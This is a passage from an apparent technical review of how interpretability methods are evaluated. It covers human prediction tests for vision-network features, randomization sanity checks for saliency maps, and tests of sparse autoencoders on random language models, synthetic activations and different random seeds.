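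Average accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every network, and neither more weights nor more training data improved it. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, which the paper calls GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for all nine networks.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the choice of test photographs. In the main experiment, these came from the very ends of each unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, taking the strongly activating one from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic. This is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' argument that a unit's extreme responses don't determine its other responses, but the feature may also have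 been harder to see in the new photographs.

### Replacing participants with a similarity measure

Testing all of Inception-V1's roughly seven thousand units this way would cost about $25,000, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a standard measure of image similarity to predict which units people would find easy. The predictions matched human judgments fairly well in the early layers of one network, but not in the later ones.

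Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a newer similarity measure adjusted to agree with human judgments. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two test photographs. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between q and the images in E. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

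p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the constant α adjusts how close the estimated probabilities are to 0 or 1. The probability p is high when each test photograph looks more like its own set of references than like the other set. Averaging p over 20 trials gives a unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 across units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to choose untested units that it predicted to be easiest and hardest. A new group of 236 participants did much better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones. The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have lower scores.

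A high score doesn't mean a unit has learned anything. A network with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to color, which is easy to match by eye. The team also warns that people could train networks to score well on the measure but still be hard to understand.

Other substitutes measure how clear a set of images is, rather than whether the images help with prediction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how easily one can see a common theme in a unit's example images. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, both the human raters and two AI models rated EnergyDPS's images the clearest.

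### Answering by elimination

A participant in the two-photograph task can be right without knowing what the unit responds to. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the test photographs does too, the other photograph must be the answer. To measure this effect, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal little or nothing about what excites it. Accuracy should then have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% interval 58.1–62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, another image network (51.3–55.9%).

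This reverses one of the comparisons from 2023. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%, but it was 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its own. The small differences among the nine networks therefore don't rank them reliably. The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness, because its formula gives a higher score when q⁻ resembles the weakly activating references. The occlusion task avoids the problem because it shows no weakly activating references, and so does the version of Borowski and colleagues' task that shows a single strongly activating image.

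Colin and colleagues asked participants either to click where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph or to describe the feature in words, instead of choosing between two photographs. Participants first saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active in those photographs. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six image networks, and the analysis covered 377 participants.

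Participants' median clicking scores, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is best, ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a network trained on labeled images. Scores for all four general-purpose networks, including DINOv2, were lower than those for the labeled-image network of the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they scored lowest on them.

The new tasks also have limitations. "Chance" means a click at a point of average activation, and people who saw no explanation might do better than that by clicking on the main object. The correct locations come from an attribution map, and when the team rescored the clicks with a different attribution method, every network's score fell, though the labeled-image network of the same size still came first. Participants saw synthetic images and photographs together, so their separate contributions can't be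 determined from these results.

### Telling a false picture from an unreadable one

Poor predictions don't prove that a visualization is unfaithful, because an accurate one may be too strange for people to understand. An unfaithful visualization shows something the unit doesn't respond to or omits much of what it does respond to.

There is some evidence that synthetic images are hard to interpret. In the occlusion task, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often pairs of participants made the same choice, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.14 among people who saw synthetic images, 0.33 among those who saw photographs and 0.28 among those who saw no references, so people seem to have interpreted the same synthetic images differently. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants also found synthetic images exhausting to understand. But experts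 did no better than other participants in that study, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain the errors.

A method can also make its images easier to read without making them more accurate. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) presents MACO, a method designed partly around human vision. People recognize objects mainly by how an image's spatial frequencies line up, so MACO adjusts only this alignment and keeps the frequencies' strengths fixed. If such a change improves people's predictions, the images may be more accurate, easier to read or both.

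An experiment on a unit with known selectivity could separate the two explanations. Suppose someone sets a unit's weights so that it responds to yellow stripes on black and to nothing else. Three groups of people would predict its response to the same new photographs:

- One group sees the visualization produced by the method under test.
- Another sees a picture of yellow and black stripes, made from the known rule but in the same visual style as the visualization.
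- The last reads a sentence saying what the unit responds to.

The group given the sentence shows whether the task is possible. If people predict well with the picture made from the rule but badly with the method's visualization, the visualization is probably false or incomplete. If they predict badly with both pictures but well with the sentence, the style is hard to read. The visualization could still be false in that case, but researchers know the rule, so they can check directly whether the visualization shows the stripes and whether it adds anything else.

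Bladon and Bent came close to the last of these checks when they visualized seven brain regions in a network that predicts brain activity. Neuroscientists already knew much about what these regions respond to, and the images became larger in scale and more complex from early to later visual areas, as expected. But that knowledge is about the brain, and the network may have learned the regions' responses imperfectly, so an image that looked wrong could have come from a flaw in either the network or the visualization method.

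## Randomizing a network's weights or labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomization tests for attribution maps in 2018. One replaces a network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels.

### The two tests

The weight test starts with a trained network, an image and an attribution map for one class. In the cascading form, the tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same image and class, and compares it with the original. The tester then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. In the independent form, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged, to find which layers the map depends on.

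Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also applied it to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing. Two distributions of random weights gave the same results.

In the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. The tester then trains a new network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of these labels right. The network can only do this by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The tester compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same when the diagnoses are randomized, it can't explain how a scan relates to its correct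 diagnosis.

### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation both on the attribution scores and on their absolute values. The two correlations can be opposite. If one map gives three pixels the scores 4, −3 and 1, and another gives them −4, 3 and −1, the rank correlation is −1 for the scores and 1 for their absolute values. These maps would look identical in a display that shows only the size of each score, even though each pixel counts for the class in one map and against it in the other.

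Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps A and B patch by patch. For each patch it uses the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σ_AB, which measures how far the scores in the two maps rise and fall together:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The small constants C₁ and C₂ dominate when both maps are nearly blank in a patch, so SSIM is close to 1. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it can be near zero for the same patch if the tiny scores are in a different order in each map. Smooth maps with large blank areas can therefore have a high SSIM and a low rank correlation.

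Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random static to find out what a low score looks like. The average score was within 0.002 of zero on both rank correlations, SSIM and a measure that compares the maps' outlines.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient map and the Grad-CAM map changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late layer by its effect on the class score and sums the weighted channels to make a coarse map.

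Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights became random. This method computes the gradient backward through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either. Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and the maps were practically indistinguishable from those of a network with completely random weights. Shuffling the digit labels changed the guided backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit.

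For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a simpler method, gave similar results.

The choice of measure also matters for Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues count as passing. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth.

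### Why an edge detector draws similar pictures

An edge detector would fail both tests, because randomizing the weights or labels can't change its output. The attribution maps most similar to its output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also hardly changed.

Adebayo and colleagues use a very simple network to show how random, untrained weights can produce outlines in a gradient map. The network slides one filter of 3 × 3 weights over a gray image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighboring positions where the ReLU is active. In a flat area of the image, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the gradient is constant, equal to either the sum of all nine weights or zero. Near an edge, only some of the positions may be active, so the gradient takes other values and an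 outline appears. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks but don't prove it.

When a method multiplies the gradient by the image, the multiplication itself also makes the result resemble the image. A photograph multiplied by random static looks like a speckled photograph. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the image still dominated the product.

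### Signs and blank pixels

Sundararajan and Taly wrote *A Note about* (2018) in reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They argue that integrated gradients appeared to fail in that paper because Adebayo and colleagues used only the absolute values of the maps.

One of their objections concerns blank pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients always gives a black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels. If a fraction k of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation is

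ρ = 3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

This value is 0.86 when half the pixels are blank and 0.98 when 80% are. The correlation of nearly 1 in the workshop paper therefore gives almost no information about the weights.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, and stayed there. It didn't reach zero because both maps are multiplied by the brightness of the same pixels. Two maps made by multiplying a digit by unrelated random numbers have an average correlation of 0.424. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

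They also object to how the maps are displayed. As the weights became random, the sum of the integrated gradients scores approached zero. But the usual display stretches each map to the full range of brightness, so a map with almost no total attribution looks as strong as the original.

Sundararajan and Taly examined only integrated gradients on MNIST. They show that the method depends on the weights, but say they have not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports their finding for a larger network, an Inception model, where the correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. The practical warning of Adebayo and colleagues still applies, though, because someone who looks at an unsigned map will still see the digit or the bird.

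### Tasks on which the right map would not change

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct saliency map for a trained network should mark the digit, and a correct map for a random network may well mark it too. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that in such cases, similar maps for the two networks are not evidence against the saliency method. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show a single object near the center.

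They designed tasks in which the two correct maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. The guided backpropagation map for a whole digit then clearly differed from the map for a random network.

In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of classes, and trained a network to name the object from the first group. For a picture with an espresso and a baboon, a correct map marks only the espresso. The network was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the espresso for this network, but marked both objects for a random one.

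Yona and Greenfeld support these claims with example maps rather than similarity scores, so it is hard to say how consistent the effect is. The examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but they don't make its maps informative on ordinary photographs. If a method draws the same bird for a trained network and a random one, that picture gives a user no evidence about the trained network, even if it happens to be correct.

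### What randomizing from the top leaves intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) began by showing that two kinds of test ranked attribution methods differently. In the first, they covered the patches each method scored highest in 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies, one at a time, and measured how quickly the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better on this test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. But when the team randomized the network's weights, guided backpropagation did worse than those two gradient methods.

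One cause is that noisy maps score well on the similarity measures. If two maps are unrelated static, their covariance is zero and SSIM is close to its minimum, which counts as the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble static, so gradient maps get good scores partly because they are noisy. The score doesn't distinguish this effect from real dependence on the weights.

The other cause is that cascading randomization leaves the lower layers unchanged. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, g(φ(x)) can't either, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of the image classifier VGG-16 and randomized the rest. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and an area of grass remained irrelevant, while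 facial features and the outline of a fish remained important.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit with random weights. If one group of inputs is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive total.

ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomizing a single layer left the network's class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful attribution map should hardly change either.

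Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map but can't rank the methods that pass. They also admit that covering patches is an imperfect test, partly because the result depends on how one covers them. Their argument about intact layers applies only while some trained layers remain. It doesn't explain guided backpropagation's nearly identical maps of the bone X-ray, because every weight in that network was random.

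### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT removes much of the noise from the maps before comparing them, by adding slight noise to the image 50 times and averaging the resulting maps for both the original and the randomized network. It also randomizes from the input layer upward, so that trained lower layers don't keep passing their features to random upper ones. After smoothing, gradient maps from the randomized network were much more similar to those from the original, as one would expect if noise had improved their earlier scores.

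Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network at once and doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result of the test is the relative increase from the original map e to the map ê of the random network:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

For example, if 90% of the pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map splits the pixels evenly between the two bins, its entropy is 0.69 and q is about 1.1. A higher q is considered better because a random network's map is expected to contain less information.

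This avoids the bias toward noisy maps but ignores pixel positions. For example, q would be zero if the map marked a bird for the trained network and an equally large patch of sky for the random one. Efficient MPRT therefore measures a different property from the original test, and it is unclear whether a faithful map must have it.

The new versions gave different rankings from the old one. Efficient MPRT placed guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the original ranking, and no method was best on every network and dataset. LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, sometimes ranked slightly below maps made of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. One of the new versions had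 the highest average in all 16 comparisons, but none scored above 0.74 and many of the differences were small.

All the attribution methods examined changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so they all passed by the yes-or-no standard of Binder and colleagues.

### What a pass or a failure means now

A failure is strong evidence against a method if the tester has randomized every layer, kept the signs of the scores, left out pixels whose scores are fixed in advance, and chosen a task on which the correct map should change. Without the last condition, a failure shows only that a user can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything on that task. High similarity after randomizing one or a few layers may not be a failure, so the tester should first check how much the network's output changed.

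Passing a randomization test still shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and a larger change in the map doesn't indicate a more faithful method. Networks trained with planted faults can provide stronger evidence because the tester knows what a correct map should mark.

### Recent guidance and case studies

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommend the weight test as one of several checks in a proposed framework for medical devices. They list it under fidelity, their word for faithfulness, along with deleting parts of the input and using a transparent model whose reasoning is known. They leave the threshold for passing to each application. In their case study on synthetic mammograms, they judged the Ablation CAM method more faithful than Eigen CAM, partly because its maps changed more under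 perturbation. Binder and colleagues' results make that part of the argument weak, though Lago and colleagues sensibly also looked at how the model's accuracy changed.

Developers of new attribution methods still use the test and sometimes conclude too much from it. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations after cascading randomization and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but random static would also give low correlations.

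*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method for explaining how close a network places two inputs to each other. The paper reports top-down, bottom-up and independent randomization for a picture of a bee compared with one of a fly. Eleven of the twelve correlations lie between −0.18 and 0.30. The exception is 0.92, for randomizing only the fourth of the four listed layers. This could mean either that the map doesn't depend on that layer or that the layer hardly affects the network's output.

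Other researchers cite the weight test as a warning but evaluate maps by altering the input instead, which involves arbitrary choices of its own. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) hide patches of breast MRI scans in the order given by each attribution map and measure the network's remaining confidence, where lower is better. When they covered the patches in black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355, so the maps seemed almost useless. When they instead blocked the network's access to the patches, the best methods scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512.

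In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey attribution methods and list failed sanity checks among the methods' common problems. They trace such problems to assumptions built into each method, such as the choice of baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### Activation maximization images

Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as suitable for any explanation method, but tried them only on attribution maps. Later work extended the tests to other kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), for example, applied them to object detectors, and other work used language models with random weights as controls for learned features. No one appears to have published either test for images made by activation maximization.

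The weight test would probably be too easy for these images to pass. Random weights give a unit a different function, so the search would almost certainly produce a different picture. Checking whether the picture still seems meaningful would be more useful. A method that searches only among realistic images could produce a convincing object for a random unit, much as an edge detector can produce a convincing outline of a bird without a classifier.

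The label test would be more demanding. In a network trained on shuffled labels, the output for "cat" responds to an arbitrary set of memorized photographs. If a visualization of that output still showed a clear cat, the cat must have come from something other than what the network learned about the label. *VITAL* would be worth testing because it models each class image on photographs of the class, so it might produce a cat for this network too.

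## Testing language-model features against random networks and synthetic data

Researchers have also applied the weight test to language models, where features are usually displayed as text passages and written descriptions instead of pictures. Most of these features come from sparse autoencoders. Synthetic activations are a more direct check than random weights because the tester chooses the features in advance and can see whether an autoencoder finds them.

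### From activations to a described feature

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of activations, x, with one activation per unit. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in combinations of units. They usually assume that a layer holds many more features than units, that each feature is a direction (a fixed pattern across the units), and that only a few features are active on any one token.

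A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The number zⱼ is the activation of feature j, and the j-th column of W_dec is that feature's direction. In its simplest form, the training loss is the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the zⱼ to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term measures whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the language model uses it.

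To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and list the passages that activate the feature most. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so another language model usually reads the passages and writes a description. Researchers then score the description. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write a description from up to 15 top passages. A separate copy then used the description to guess which of 100 new passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, at varying strengths, and the score was the share of correct guesses.

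A description can score well on such a balanced test and still be much too broad. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 1,000, and its description correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. In ordinary text, fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the description would activate the feature, because inactive passages are so much more common.

### Features of random Pythia models

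Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- In one, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix.
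- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into its starting list of activations, and the matching table at the output.
- The last was the model as it stood before training began.

They also built a control that should fail. It kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so the activations carried no information about the text.

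For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features. It was then given examples with certain tokens marked and judged whether those tokens had activated the feature. Heap and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a correct example receives a higher rating than an incorrect one and is 0.5 for random guessing.

In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The reconstruction measures were also much closer between the trained and random models than between either and the control. The gap in description scores between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest model, so the result depends on model size.

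The descriptions of the random models' features may well be correct. If a feature of a random network is active only on the token "lion", "the word lion" describes it accurately. This resembles Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the weight test on digits, where a correct map might mark the digit whether the network is trained or random. The experiment with random models still shows that a high average score is not evidence that a network has learned the concepts described.

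Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that the scores missed. For each feature, they measured the entropy of its activation across tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated tokens also has an entropy of about 2.1.

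They offer two hypotheses for why random networks yield readable features. One is that text already consists of a few active features at a time, and random layers preserve this. If x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries and the columns of D are the feature directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active, but they point in new directions. The other hypothesis is that random layers make activations sparser than their input. In a small experiment, Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. Autoencoders could reconstruct the two outputs almost equally well with few active features, although the inputs had differed greatly.

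Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. Sparsity created by the layers could help explain the good reconstruction scores, but it can't produce readable descriptions by itself. A description can predict a feature's activation only if information about the tokens survives. In the control, no token information survived, and the descriptions were nearly useless.

### Recovering features chosen in advance

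Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on synthetic activations, so they didn't need to know what a language model has learned. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each activation was a sum of some of these directions, 20 on average, with random strengths. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones, which nobody knows for a real language model.

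The four designs in the comparison limit the number of active features in different ways. TopK keeps a fixed number for each input, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka also requires smaller groups of its features to reconstruct the input on their own.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions, which shows that the task was possible. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 true directions.

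In a more realistic version, some features were about 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the features those three recovered were among the most common.

These two numbers are compatible because, with the probabilities in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. An autoencoder that finds only those features can explain over half of the variance, and more if it roughly approximates the rest. Explained variance weights each feature by how often it occurs, so it is a poor measure of how well an autoencoder recovers rare features, which could include the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

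### How realistic the synthetic data are

Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent of one another, unlike real concepts (a text about a golden retriever is also about a dog). They argue that failure on this simple case is informative because realistic data would be harder. That is plausible but not certain, since their data also pack features unusually close together. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its closest neighbor.

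*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and less crowded test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a feature's similarity to its closest neighbor averages about 0.15. Some features tend to occur together. Two thirds of all the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings can't be active together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The autoencoders have only 4,096 features, because researchers expect a real language model to have more features than any autoencoder can hold.

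No autoencoder design recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each learned feature as a detector for its closest true feature and computed its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of true occurrences it catches. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Autoencoders never see labels, so the comparison is unequal, but it shows that the information needed to detect those features was available.

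This is close to a best case for sparse autoencoders, because every feature is a direction. Failures here can't be explained by features not being directions, an explanation defenders sometimes suggest for failures on language models.

The benchmark also reproduces several patterns from real language models. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct activations relatively poorly but do well on other tests, while a design called Matching Pursuit reconstructs them well but does worse on those tests. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its features matched the true ones less well. These similarities make the synthetic data more credible, but different data could produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns" and say nobody knows how many features a language model has or how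 strongly they correlate.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark, and TopK again matched the true features best. But Matryoshka came last, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first among the designs they tested, which did not include plain TopK. The two teams used different measures. Korznikov and colleagues found the closest learned feature for each true one, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired features one to one, which leaves out true features that a small autoencoder has no room for. Differences in training may also have contributed. These benchmarks don't yet give a reliable ranking of designs.

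Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they use on real models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and added a perfect one made from the true features. One popular score measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, such as one that confuses a person's profession with their gender. At its standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. Probing, which measures how well a few features can classify a concept, tracked the autoencoders' true quality more closely. But when probing used 16 features, nearly every autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy on the simplest tasks, so the score barely distinguished good autoencoders from mediocre ones.

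Description scores are the most common evidence that a feature is meaningful, but they haven't been tested this way. Chanin couldn't do so because synthetic features have no meaning in words.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Heap and colleagues had randomized the language model, but this experiment kept the model's trained weights and randomized part of the autoencoder. A "frozen decoder" has random feature directions that stay fixed during training. A "soft-frozen decoder" can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A "frozen encoder" uses fixed random weights to determine when each feature is active, but it can learn the activation threshold.

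The paper's summary says that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders. It gives 0.87 against 0.90 for description scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test swaps feature activations to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts about Paris alone. The detailed results for the BatchTopK design show that the probing and editing figures come from different baselines:

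| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the fully trained autoencoder on every measure, and the raw scores make the gaps look smaller than they are. Guessing scores 0.50 in probing. An autoencoder that changes nothing scores about half the points in editing, because half the score is for leaving other facts intact. On another model, Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, but it still scored 0.485 in editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. On this scale, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a poor result.

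The soft-frozen decoder did best of the three baselines, but it is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to nearly any other direction, so the decoder can still learn a lot. Both decoder baselines also have fully trained encoders, and a description score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

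When Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit, a minimum similarity of 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. This supports their claim that the scores depend only weakly on the exact directions. Across two language models, three layers and two designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore usually helps, but often by so little that a good score alone can't prove an autoencoder has found the right features. The team didn't test transcoders, which predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations.

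### Features that depend on the random seed

If a language model had one correct set of features and autoencoders found it, training an autoencoder twice from different random starting weights should give the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

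Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased the fraction. Autoencoders trained with the simple penalty on z shared a larger fraction than TopK ones.

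Many unshared features still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different description. Someone who trained only the other autoencoder might never have found this feature.

Korznikov and colleagues may have found part of the reason. In one autoencoder, most feature directions were still close to their random starting points after 5% of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final value of 0.86. If directions don't move far, the seed has a large influence on where they end up. The team measured this early in training, so it doesn't show how far the directions had moved by the end.

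Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that features are correct. TopK autoencoders were the least stable across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's comparison but recovered the most true features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data. Shared starting weights can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection, all started from the same seed, and they suspect that this influenced an earlier finding that features match across layers.

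A measure of agreement also needs a baseline, because two large sets of random directions will contain some similar pairs by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses random directions as that baseline. When computing power limited training, reconstruction could seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between decoders trained from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level.

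### Treating explanations as statistical estimates

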